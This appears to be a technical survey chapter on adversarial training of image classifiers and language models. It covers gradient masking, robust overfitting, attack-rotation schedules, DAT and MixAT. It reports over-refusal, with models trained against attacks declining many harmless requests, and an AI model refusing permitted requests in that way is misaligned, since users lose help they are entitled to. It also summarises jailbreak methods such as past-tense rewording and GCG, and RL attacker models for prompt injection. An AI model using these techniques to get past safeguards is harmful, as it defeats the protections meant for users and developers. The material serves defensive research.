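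The cause was in the network's first layer, which had learned thresholds at about 0.3 and 0.7. Most pixels in a digit image are 0, and a change of 0.3 or less cannot push them over the lower threshold, so the thresholds are a sound defence against the attack used in training. An $L_2$ attack can concentrate its change on a few pixels and push them well past 0.3. But the loss stays flat until a pixel crosses the threshold and then jumps, so the gradient through a pixel below the threshold is zero and gives the attack no information about which pixels to change.

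Training can reward gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network directly on gradient-based $L_2$ attacks, and it kept 74.7% accuracy against them, while the masked network kept 78.1%. Against the worst of all the $L_2$ attacks for each image, the directly trained network kept 71.8% and the masked network kept 11.3%. The masked network is far weaker overall, but it scores higher against the attack used in training, so the training loss would give a developer no reason to reject it.

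To check for masking, developers can try attacks that need no gradients from the defended model. R2D2 passes part of this check. GCG could no longer reach a low loss against it, which masking could explain, but GCG text optimised on other models, which doesn't depend on R2D2's gradients, also stopped working. The defence against GCG therefore looks real, if narrow. The Gemini 2.5 results are harder to interpret. Beam search, which follows the probability of the attacker's function call, nearly stopped working, perhaps because the weakness it exploited had gone or because the probabilities no longer guided the search. TAP, which needs only the visible output, remained effective.

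### Robust overfitting

A model can also do well on its training attacks because it has fitted those examples too closely. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that this overfitting harms adversarially trained models, though it rarely does much harm in ordinary deep learning, where developers commonly train for as long as they can. They trained a network on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and tracked its robust error, the share of test images it misclassifies under attack. Robust error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each update). By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on the attacked training images had kept falling.

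The same thing happened on the other three image datasets. On ImageNet, continuing to train a published robust model raised its robust error from 62.7% to 85.5%. Larger networks were more robust overall but also overfitted.

The test attacks here were the same type and strength as the training attacks. The program generated new training attacks against the current network throughout, but the network had fitted the particular photographs that those attacks altered. Robust overfitting can therefore make a model fail even the easiest test of generality, which is new samples from the adversary it trained on.

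Stopping training early worked best among the simple remedies. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust error on them during training and kept the best version of the network. On a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9%, against 46.7% if they had used the test set to choose the version. Standard methods for reducing overfitting did not do significantly better than early stopping. Adding 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels lowered the error to 40.2%, but only when combined with early stopping. Early stopping also let the basic method match the published results of newer algorithms, so some of their apparent progress had come from choosing a good moment to stop.

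How far this applies to language models is uncertain. Rice and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch for many passes over the data, while adversarial fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes over a pretrained model. But fine-tuning often uses a small set of attacks, and a fixed list of written attacks is easier to memorise than attacks that change at every step. Developers can check with little extra work by saving several versions of the model during fine-tuning and testing each on attacks held out of training.

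### Thin coverage of harmful requests

Some of the most effective jailbreaks involve no optimisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used a language model to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. Within 20 attempts per request, this worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o for 88% of the requests, compared with 1% for direct requests. A single attempt worked for 57%.

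R2D2 went from 23% to 98% with GPT-4 as the judge, so training against an optimised attack had given it almost no protection against a change of tense. With Llama-3 as the judge, the rise was smaller, from 21% to 56%. Rewriting requests in the future tense worked almost as well on R2D2 (94%) but less well on most other models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest this may be because the models' fine-tuning data contains more harmful requests about the future, or because models treat questions about history as less harmful.

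Their fine-tuning experiment supports the view that the model's training lacked past-tense examples. They took 50 of the requests, produced 394 past-tense versions, paired each with a refusal, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs together with ordinary conversations. Then they tested it on past-tense versions of the other 50 requests. The attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the data, and to 0% when they made up 5%. So once the model had been trained on past-tense examples, it could also refuse past-tense requests on new topics. But it also refused more harmless borderline requests. The share it refused rose from 3% to 6% when refusals made up 2% of the data, to 22% at 5%, and to 61% at 30%.

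Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, offer a general account of such failures. It compares two averages of the worst-case loss $W$ from the min-max formula:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\,[\,W(\theta,x,y)\,], \qquad R_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(\theta,x_i,y_i)$$

The population risk $R_{\text{pop}}$ is an average over $q$, the full distribution of prompts and answers in natural language. Developers can only minimise the empirical risk $R_{\text{emp}}$, the average over the $n$ examples they have. A stronger attack program improves the estimate of $W$ around each example, but not in regions of language without examples. A model can therefore resist every optimised variation of its training prompts and still answer a past-tense question, because that question is an ordinary sentence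 far from anything in the training set.

Hu and colleagues also give translation into other languages as an example of this gap, but the evidence is mixed. They cite a 2023 attack on GPT-4 that used languages with little training text, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite work finding that refusal training tends to carry over between languages. Both can be true if refusal training carries over less well to languages the model has seen less of.

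Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), fills the gap with generated prompts. Ordinary language models write from left to right, which suits them to answering prompts, but a diffusion language model can fill in blanks anywhere in a text. Hu and colleagues give the diffusion model LLaDA the start of a harmful answer and have it fill in a prompt that could have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they sample 1,000 prompts, try them on the model they want to defend and keep the 16 that draw out the most harmful answers. They then train the model on these 1,600 prompts while applying continuous attacks, which alter the numbers representing a prompt inside the model instead of the prompt's words.

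The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama3-8B, a small open model. Best-of-N makes 1,000 random changes to spelling and capitals, and Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. The last column is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answers, so higher is better.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
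| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Continuous attacks only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Continuous attacks and GCG (MixAT) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

DAT trains on both continuous attacks and diffusion prompts, which protect against different attacks. A model trained only on continuous attacks remains vulnerable to Inpainting, and one trained only on diffusion prompts remains vulnerable to Best-of-N. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after DAT, compared with 75% after MixAT.

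However, nearly all of DAT's lead comes from Inpainting, which generates its prompts by the same method used to produce DAT's training data. MixAT does about as well as DAT or better on the other attacks. Hu and colleagues also did not test past-tense or translated requests, the failures that motivate the paper. Their results show that DAT makes a model robust to prompts from a diffusion model on requests from a different benchmark. It is still unclear whether DAT closes the gap for natural rewordings in general.

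In the paper's follow-up experiments, increasing the number of diffusion prompts used in training from 1 to 16 per behaviour cut Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. But when the researchers trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts, Inpainting succeeded on 61% of requests, more than after training on one effective prompt. So adding examples helped only when they came from the region where harmful answers are likely.

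Hu and colleagues also prove that the risk DAT minimises is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the population risk if the loss never exceeds $M$ in size and the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones by an average total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. The proof assumes that $\varepsilon$ is small, which nobody can check because the true distribution of language is unknown. It also assumes that harmful answers are drawn from their full natural distribution, but the training answers come from a list of 100 behaviours, which a better prompt generator would not extend.

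### What more adversaries could cure

Surface marks are the easiest of the four causes to fix. If a second adversary's attacks lack the mark, relying on it no longer works and the model has to learn something else. This doesn't help if both attacker models have collapsed onto the same trick, because their attacks then share the same marks and the model can keep relying on them.

The kind of adversary used in training matters more for preventing gradient masking than the number of adversaries. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on gradient-based $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks together, and it learned the same thresholds as before. It kept 75.7% accuracy against the gradient-based $L_2$ attack but 59.7% against the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Training with a gradient-free attack would expose the weakness, but such attacks take more computation.

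Training against more adversaries doesn't prevent overfitting and may make it worse. When Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on two types of attack on CIFAR10, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. On attacked test images, the better of the two networks trained on $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks reached 61.1%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they could not find features that resist both attacks. Early stopping and more underlying data address overfitting directly.

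New adversaries improve thin coverage only if they reach new requests. Many attack programs start from a list of harmful requests and vary the wording, so ten programs using the same list still cover only its topics. A defence trained on separate attacks can also be weaker against combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on digits with $L_\infty$ noise and on rotated digits. Its accuracy was 83.8% when the attacker could choose either change for each image, and 62.6% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

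Even with ideal training, robustness to one attack can exclude robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple task in which a classifier must recover a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, from one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = y \text{ with probability } p_0,\ \text{otherwise } -y; \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \quad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, and each weak feature is random noise whose average leans slightly, by $\eta$, towards the correct label. An $L_\infty$ attack can change every feature by up to $2\eta$. This barely moves $x_0$ when $d$ is large, but it makes all the weak features lean towards the wrong label on average. An $L_1$ attack can change the features by a total of 2, which is just enough to reverse $x_0$.

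Now take a positive example under the $L_\infty$ attack. Its strong feature looks positive and its weak features look negative. A negative example under the $L_1$ attack looks exactly the same, so the classifier can't tell which of the two it has. Let $a$ be the probability that it answers $+1$ on inputs of this kind, and $b$ the probability that it answers $+1$ when the strong feature looks negative and the weak ones positive. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

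$$A_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b), \qquad A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + b - a), \qquad A_\infty + A_1 = 1$$

A classifier that is 90% accurate against the $L_\infty$ attack is therefore at most 10% accurate against the $L_1$ attack. No classifier has a higher average accuracy across the two attacks than one that always gives the same answer.

The conflict between attack types is less extreme on real images. Judging by CIFAR10 networks trained on one type each, a single network could have reached 66.2% accuracy against $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks if the two did not conflict. It reached 61.1%, about five points less. The loss was larger on MNIST. Separate networks kept 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy against $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks, while the networks trained on all three kept only about 50% when the attacker could choose the type for each image. Gradient masking accounts for part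 of that shortfall.

The proof requires two inputs that look the same after the attacks but have different correct answers. Jailbreaks can conflict in this way with legitimate requests that resemble them, but not with each other, since refusing is right for every harmful request however the attacker words it. After DAT, Qwen2.5-14B answered 46% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests, down from 75%.

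## How are several adversaries rotated in training?

A developer with several adversaries must choose which ones the model faces at each training step. Let $A_1,\dots,A_K$ be the adversaries, and let $A_k(x)$ be adversary $k$'s attacked version of input $x$. The model's average loss against that adversary is $R_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[L(\theta, A_k(x), y)]$. Most published methods are variants of five schedules.

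### Five schedules

A fixed mixture minimises a weighted average of the losses, with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, R_k(\theta)$$

With equal weights, this is the "avg" strategy of Tramèr and Boneh. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) points out that it prepares the model for an attacker who picks a type of attack at random. The developer can run all $K$ adversaries on every example, or draw one at random for each step, which targets the same average with about $1/K$ of the compute.

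The second schedule trains on whichever attack does most damage to each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{k}\, L(\theta, A_k(x), y)\right]$$

This "max" strategy prepares the model for an attacker who chooses freely, which is the more realistic assumption for jailbreaks and prompt injections. But the developer has to generate all $K$ attacks to find the worst one, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of adversaries.

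A round-robin takes the adversaries in turn, so that step $t$ uses adversary $1 + ((t-1) \bmod K)$. Adaptive sampling draws the adversary at random, with probabilities that follow its current attack success rate $s_k$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{\beta s_j}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours the more successful adversaries. At $\beta = 0$ every adversary is equally likely to be chosen, and at very large $\beta$ the model faces only the most successful one.

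The last schedule keeps a growing pool $\mathcal{P}$ of old attackers. Whenever a new attacker $A_{\text{new}}$ beats the current model, the developer trains on a blend of new and old, then adds the new attacker to the pool:

$$\min_{\theta}\; (1-\rho)\, R_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{P}} R_j(\theta)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of training that replays old attackers.

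| Schedule | Aim | Cost in attacks | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed mixture | A low average success rate | $K$ per example, or one with random draws | The average hides an attack that still works |
| Worst attack per example | A low success rate for an attacker who chooses freely | $K$ per example | One strong attack supplies nearly all the training data |
| Round-robin | Equal exposure to every attack | One per example | Training spends time on attacks the model already resists |
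| Sampling by success rate | More practice where the model fails | One per example, plus regular tests of all $K$ | An attack the model cannot learn takes over |
| Growing pool | Resistance to new attackers without losing the old | One per example, plus the training of each new attacker | Each old attacker's share shrinks as the pool grows |

On images, training on the worst attack and training on the average gave similar results. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker choose the attack type for each image, networks trained on the worst attack kept 61.1% accuracy on CIFAR10 with $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks, and networks trained on the average kept 59.4%. With $L_\infty$ attacks and rotations, the figures were 65.7% and 65.2%. They tested on 1,000 images, so gaps this small could be chance. The networks also tended to resist either every attack on an image or none, so a better schedule would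 have little room to improve accuracy. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) likewise found a slight advantage for a worst-case strategy over averaging, but not in every test, and least reliably when the attacks differed greatly in strength.

The worst-case schedule also fails when one adversary is much stronger than the others. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), raising the strength of one attack made its loss the largest on most images, and the network ended up much like one trained on that attack alone. The developer then runs $K$ adversaries but gets the benefit of only one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposes merging the adversaries into a single search that draws on all the attack types at each step, which can find stronger attacks than separate searches. This works for pixel changes because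 one gradient can guide all of them, but a program that appends odd-looking text and a model that rewords requests have no such step in common.

### A weighting example

In an invented example with $\beta = 3$, three attackers succeed in 10%, 20% and 60% of attempts. Their weights are $e^{0.3} = 1.35$, $e^{0.6} = 1.82$ and $e^{1.8} = 6.05$. Dividing each by their sum, 9.22, gives sampling shares of about 15%, 20% and 66%. With $\beta = 10$, the third attacker's share would be nearly 98%, and the model would almost never train against the other two.

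If training works, these shares adjust automatically. Once the third attacker's success rate falls to 20%, its share equals the second attacker's.

But the model may be unable to learn to resist the third attack, perhaps because the attack's inputs look exactly like legitimate requests or because the judge counts harmless answers as successes. The attack's success rate then stays at 60% while the others fall towards zero, and its share of training rises to $6.05/(1+1+6.05)$, about 75%, even though the model makes no progress on it. The schedule gives the first two attacks more training only after the model has started to fail on them again. Continued training on the third attack can also do damage, since a model that can't tell the attack from a legitimate request can still lower the attack's success rate by refusing both.

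One remedy is to weight attackers by how much the model has recently improved against them instead of by their success rates. Suppose the three success rates fell by 4, 10 and 0 percentage points over the last round, and the weights are proportional to $\exp(10 \times \text{improvement})$. The attackers' shares of training are then about 29%, 52% and 19%. The third attacker keeps a large enough share that the developer would notice if the model began to learn to resist it. However, its attack still works 60% of the time, and stopping it would need something other than fine-tuning, such as a filter outside the model. A simpler precaution is to cap each attacker's share, which reserves some training for the others and doesn't require estimating improvement.

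### Why the newest attacker is not enough

When developers train a new attacker against the current model, dropping earlier attackers that the model already beats can make it vulnerable to them again. For example, a model with a single parameter $\theta$ might have loss $(\theta - 1)^2$ under attack A and $(\theta + 1)^2$ under attack B. The loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$ under A and at $\theta = -1$ under B, so a model that has learned to resist A gets worse against it when trained only against B.

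Training on A alone moves $\theta$ to 1, where the loss under A is 0 and the loss under B is 4, so any attacker looking for a weakness finds B. Training on B alone then moves $\theta$ to $-1$, where the losses are reversed and the next attacker finds A again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, and each round looks like a success because the loss against the newest attacker falls from 4 to 0. Training on both equally settles at $\theta = 0$, where each loss is 1.

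The length of each attacker's turn also matters. Suppose each update moves $\theta$ a fifth of the way towards the value that minimises the loss under the current attack. If the attacks alternate at every update, $\theta$ stays within about 0.11 of zero and neither loss rises above 1.24. If each attack is used for ten updates in a row, $\theta$ swings between $-0.81$ and $0.81$, and the loss under the attack not in use reaches 3.3.

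Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, measured this kind of forgetting in a CIFAR10 network that already resisted $L_\infty$ attacks. They fine-tuned the network for three passes over the data on one attack at a time and recorded the change in its accuracy against eleven attacks. Fine-tuning on Gabor noise, a pattern of wavy stripes, raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points over the eleven attacks, and fine-tuning on $L_1$ attacks raised it by 5.3. Fine-tuning on a wood-grain pattern lowered average accuracy by 10.8 points, and fine-tuning on JPEG distortion lowered it by 9.0. Training on $L_\infty$ attacks raised accuracy against $L_2$ attacks, but training on $L_2$ attacks lowered it against $L_\infty$ attacks.

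Training on one attack at a time left the network slightly worse off overall, with an average loss of about 1.3 points across all 121 pairs. The sizes of the individual transfers are less certain because Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as sequential. Some of the gain from Gabor noise may therefore be robustness that earlier rounds had destroyed and this round restored.

They explain the losses by how far the parameters move during one attack's turn. Suppose the network has finished training on one attack and starts on the next. To a good approximation, the average loss over the two attacks is still lower at the end of the second turn than at its start if the parameters have moved a distance of less than

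$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

The gradient $\nabla R_{\text{avg}}$ shows how steeply the average loss changes at the start of the turn, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the loss's greatest curvature there. The angle $\psi$ is between the direction that helps against the new attack and the direction that helps on average. When the two attacks conflict, $\cos\psi$ is small and only a short turn is safe. In the one-parameter model, the slope at $\theta = 1$ is 2, the curvature is 2 and $\cos\psi = 1$, so the limit is a distance of 2, which reaches $\theta = -1$. The average loss there is back at its starting value, and it is lowest halfway, at $\theta = 0$.

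The conflict is probably milder for language models, since refusing is the right response to every jailbreak. Forgetting is still possible, because training on one attack doesn't constrain how the model responds to another.

### Replay, response oracles and leagues

Replay adds the missing constraint. In the one-parameter model, suppose B is the newest attack and the old attack A gets a share $\rho$ of the training. Training then settles at $\theta = 2\rho - 1$. The loss under A is 4 with no replay, 2.56 with a 20% share, and 1 with a 50% share. A small amount of replay helps a little when two attacks conflict directly, but doesn't solve the problem. With ten old attackers, a 20% share split evenly gives each one only 2% of the training.

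Research on games offers a more principled way to choose the replay share than guesswork. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles for games between learning programs. The method keeps a pool of strategies for each player and works in rounds. Each round, it plays every strategy in one pool against every strategy in the other and uses the results to calculate how often each player should use each strategy. Each player then trains a new strategy (the "response") against the opponent's mixture of strategies and adds it to their pool.

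An invented example shows how this sets the training mixture. One version of a model, trained on attack A, fails on 5% of A's attempts and 60% of B's. Another version, trained on B, fails on 50% of A's attempts and 5% of B's. Let the attacker use A with probability $p$. The attacker is safe from a clever choice of version when both versions fail equally often:

$$0.05p + 0.60(1-p) = 0.50p + 0.05(1-p)$$

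The solution is $p = 0.55$, where each version fails on about 30% of attempts. The developer would therefore train the next version on 55% A and 45% B. If that version has a new weakness, an attacker trained against it will find the weakness and add a column to the table.

DeepMind used a related design in 2019 for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that practises only against its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies without improving. AlphaStar's league kept frozen copies of earlier players, and the main players practised more often against copies that tended to beat them. The league also contained exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses in other players.

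In adversarial fine-tuning, the frozen players can be either stored attack texts or old attacker models. Stored texts take almost no compute to replay, but they are static, and the model may memorise them. An old attacker model can write fresh attacks against the current version of the defended model, but running it takes more compute. Neither helps much if mode collapse has left every member of the pool using the same trick. Developers usually release a single model, so they need a pool of attackers more than a pool of defenders, though pools of defenders are useful in self-play.

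R2D2, the defence built on the search program GCG, keeps a pool of attacks but overwrites them during training instead of preserving earlier versions, as a league would. An attack that worked at step 100 may therefore be gone by step 400, when the model might have become vulnerable to it again.

### Attacks from outside the trained model

A second advantage of a pool of old attackers is that the model being trained cannot weaken attacks that come from somewhere else. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this on image classifiers.

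At the time, adversarial training on large image collections relied on single-step attacks, which compute one gradient and change every pixel in the direction it indicates. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this training led to gradient masking: the network developed sharp bends in its loss close to each image, so the gradient pointed in a direction unhelpful to the attacker. The single-step attack reached 19% of the loss of a stronger, iterative attack on an ordinary Inception v3 network, but 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of images under a single-step attack computed from its own gradient, and 64.8% when the attack first took a small random step.

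Ensemble adversarial training adds attacks computed on other networks with fixed parameters. For each batch of images, the program picks at random whether the attacks come from the network in training or from one of the fixed networks. Tramèr and colleagues then tested the trained network on attacks transferred from three other networks not used in training. The table gives error rates for Inception v3, so lower is better.

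| Source of training attacks | Unaltered images | Own single-step attack | Worst of 20 transferred attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| The network itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Itself and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Itself and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

On a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, the error rate under the worst transferred attack fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. Most of the improvement came from adding any outside attacks. A third fixed network lowered the error in the last column by only 0.6 points, and raised the error under the network's own attack by 13.3 points, because the share of batches that used that attack fell from a third to a quarter. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the attacks from the model in training, and that greater diversity adds little. However,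 their attacks all used the same single-step method and differed only in which network produced them, so the experiment does not rule out larger gains from different kinds of attack.

The fixed networks' gradients can be computed once in advance, so each batch takes less computation. However, training took 280 passes over the data, compared with 187 for the standard method, partly because the batches were smaller. The networks trained this way remained vulnerable to iterative attacks by someone who knew their parameters. Tramèr and colleagues also prove a bound on the error under a future transferred attack, which holds only if that attack is not much stronger on average than those used in training.

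A 2017 public competition on adversarial images showed why the choice of metric matters for such defences. The organisers ranked entries by average accuracy over all submitted attacks. The winner averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some individual attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy scored at least 53.6% against every attack. It added random changes to images before passing them to an ensemble-trained network.

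### Letting a bandit algorithm choose

Wang and colleagues based a schedule on the transfers they had measured. They treated the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide money between those that have paid well and those that are largely untested. Each attack is a machine, and its payout is the improvement in overall robustness after training on it.

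The reward $R_v$ for attack $v$ has two parts. One is the rate at which the logarithm of the loss under $v$ has been falling over its recent turns. Logarithms put weak and strong attacks on the same scale, so an attack doesn't win merely because its losses are large. The other part is credit for changes in the losses under other attacks. If the loss under blur falls between two of blur's turns, and the network trained three times on fog and once on snow in the meantime, fog gets about three quarters of the credit. If the loss rises, fog gets most of the blame. The score is

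$$\tilde{R}_v = e^{\alpha R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log \sum_j N_j}{N_v}}$$

where $N_v$ counts how often the schedule has chosen attack $v$ and $\alpha$ sets the influence of the reward. The second term is large for attacks that have had few turns, so the schedule keeps returning to them. The probability of choosing an attack is proportional to its score, multiplied by a weight for the attack's importance.

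This reward addresses the problem of unlearnable attacks, because an attack's own loss brings little reward once it stops falling. The credit for other attacks is cruder because it depends on which attacks came up in the same interval, so an attack could be credited with an improvement that another one caused.

The experiments used three image datasets and 21 attacks. All schedules in the table started from the same pretrained network and ran for ten passes over the data. The figures are weighted average accuracies under attack over five runs.

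| Schedule | CIFAR10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed order | 51.2% | 27.1% | 53.0% | 2,375 s |
| One attack at random | 51.4% | 27.5% | 55.9% | 2,387 s |
| One attack, favouring those the network resists least | 51.5% | 27.6% | 56.3% | 2,391 s |
| One attack, chosen by the bandit | 51.8% | 28.0% | 57.8% | 2,408 s |
| All 21 attacks, averaged | 51.5% | 27.4% | 56.3% | 47,241 s |
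| All 21 attacks, with conflicting gradients adjusted | 52.1% | 28.1% | 57.6% | 47,824 s |

The first four rows allow a fair comparison of schedules because they require practically the same amount of computation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they differ by less than one point, hardly more than the variation between runs. The schedules do differ on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where the bandit gained nearly two points over random sampling and the fixed order lost almost three. Wang and colleagues suspect that a network can overfit to the order of the attacks. When the bandit's reward left out the credit for other attacks, its SVHN result dropped to 55.8%, about the same as random sampling, so that credit produced the gain.

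Averaging over all 21 attacks at every step took 20 times as much compute as drawing one at random, and was at most half a point better on any dataset.

The table has no worst-case figures, and the tests used the same 21 attacks as the training. A schedule could improve these averages while leaving the model highly vulnerable to one attack. In a separate comparison on a public benchmark of robustness to several attacks, the bandit beat the best-known method for one of four network designs and scored slightly lower for the other three. For two of those three, it used much less computation, in one case a twelfth as much.

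### MixAT

*MIXAT* (2025) trains language models on two kinds of attack together. The discrete attacks are persuasive rewordings of harmful requests, drawn from 40 strategies. The continuous attacks alter the model's internal representation of a prompt, as in DAT. Continuous attacks take far less compute than searching for text, but usually produce inputs that no user could type.

The paper tests a plain rotation, called DualAT, which picks one kind of attack for each batch. MixAT instead applies the continuous attack on top of the reworded request. By default, MixAT uses reworded requests in half the batches and the original requests in the other half, and applies the continuous attack to both.

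The paper reports a worst-case rate, the share of 40 harmful requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeds. The attacks include GCG, three programs that reword requests, and human-written jailbreaks. The table also shows how many of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding requests each model answers (higher is better) and the estimated training cost.

| Training | Zephyr-7B, worst case | Zephyr-7B, harmless answered | Llama3-8B, worst case | Llama3-8B, harmless answered | Cost for Zephyr-7B |
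| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original | 100% | 99% | 90% | 98% | – |
| Continuous attacks | 67.5% | 50% | 82.5% | 48% | $20 |
| Rewordings | 77.5% | 94% | 70% | 84% | $9 |
| Either kind (DualAT) | 22.5% | 47% | 37.5% | 33% | not reported |
| Both at once (MixAT) | 15% | 74% | 25% | 40% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 7.5% | 56% | 15% | 48% | $80 |

Training on only one kind of attack protects neither model. Rotating between the two kinds removes most of the weakness, and combining them removes more. On two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT's worst-case rates were 15% and 7.5%. R2D2, which trains on GCG alone, had a worst-case rate of 77.5% on Zephyr-7B and cost about $192.

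With only 40 requests, each request changes the rate by 2.5 points, and repeated attacks on the same model can give very different results. Three attacks on one model trained on continuous attacks gave worst-case rates of 70%, 40% and 55%. Tests of nine mixing ratios on Zephyr-7B give stronger evidence that combining attacks works better than alternating them. MixAT had a lower worst-case rate than DualAT at eight of the nine ratios, with an average of 14% against 38%.

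These gains came with over-refusal. Llama3-8B answered 98% of the harmless requests before training and 40% afterwards. The 74% for Zephyr-7B is unreliable, since three training runs that differed only in random seed gave 88%, 74% and 63%.

The worst case also covers only the listed attacks, and the list omits the diffusion-model prompts that defeated a version of MixAT in Hu and colleagues' tests.

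Another experiment seems to conflict with ensemble adversarial training, because attacks that the trained model couldn't influence gave worse results. When the researchers generated all the training attacks against the original model instead of the model as it changed, the worst-case rate rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B and more than doubled for Llama3-8B, to 52.5%. The likely reason is that Tramèr and colleagues were replacing a weak attack that their network had learned to spoil, while *MIXAT* uses an iterative search that keeps finding new weaknesses as the model changes. A schedule that mixes fresh attacks on the current model with attacks from elsewhere would guard against both problems.

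### Rotation and fixed mixtures at equal cost

None of the language-model studies described so far compares rotation with a fixed mixture at equal compute. DualAT and MixAT come closest, but they differ in how they build the attacks, and both keep their mixing ratio fixed. The image results suggest that random sampling would be a hard baseline to beat, but they may not carry over to language models. Image attacks of different types take roughly similar amounts of computation, while generating one GCG attack can take many times as much as rewording a request.

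A fair comparison would also need many more than 40 test requests. Distinguishing a worst-case rate of 15% from one of 20%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would take about 900 requests per model.

Comparisons between training mixtures need to account for cost as well as the number of steps. In *MIXAT*, making GCG attacks 10% of the mixture halved the worst-case rate on Zephyr-7B but raised the training cost from about $11 to $80. That $80 would have paid for roughly seven times as much training on rewordings and continuous attacks alone, but the paper does not test whether this would have lowered the rate as much.

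## Do more attacks help, or more kinds of attack?

A rotation schedule can only vary the techniques in the training data, and much of that data now comes from attacker models trained by reinforcement learning. These models can write thousands of working attacks, but the usefulness of those attacks depends on how many techniques they contain. A technique is a way of getting the target model to obey, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. The same technique can appear in many wordings and serve many goals.

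### Why attacker models repeat themselves

Attacker models such as PISmith and RL-Hammer learn from the same kind of group comparison that PIPETTE uses for defenders. Each candidate attack in a group earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and training changes its probability in proportion to

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that early in training one candidate in a group of six works. It gets a weight of 2.24 and the five failures get −0.45 each, so training strongly favours whatever trick the successful candidate used. Later, five of the six use that trick and succeed, while the sixth tries something new and fails. The five now get 0.45 each and the sixth gets −2.24. Experiments become expensive as soon as the attacker has one reliable trick.

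Even an attacker that already knows several tricks has a reason to use only the most successful one. If trick A works on 60% of attempts and trick B on 50%, an attacker that uses A for a share $p$ of its attempts and B for the rest has an average success rate of $0.5 + 0.1p$, which is highest when it never uses B. Using only A is the right choice for measuring how often a model fails, but a developer who collects the attacks for training gets no examples of B, although B works nearly as well.

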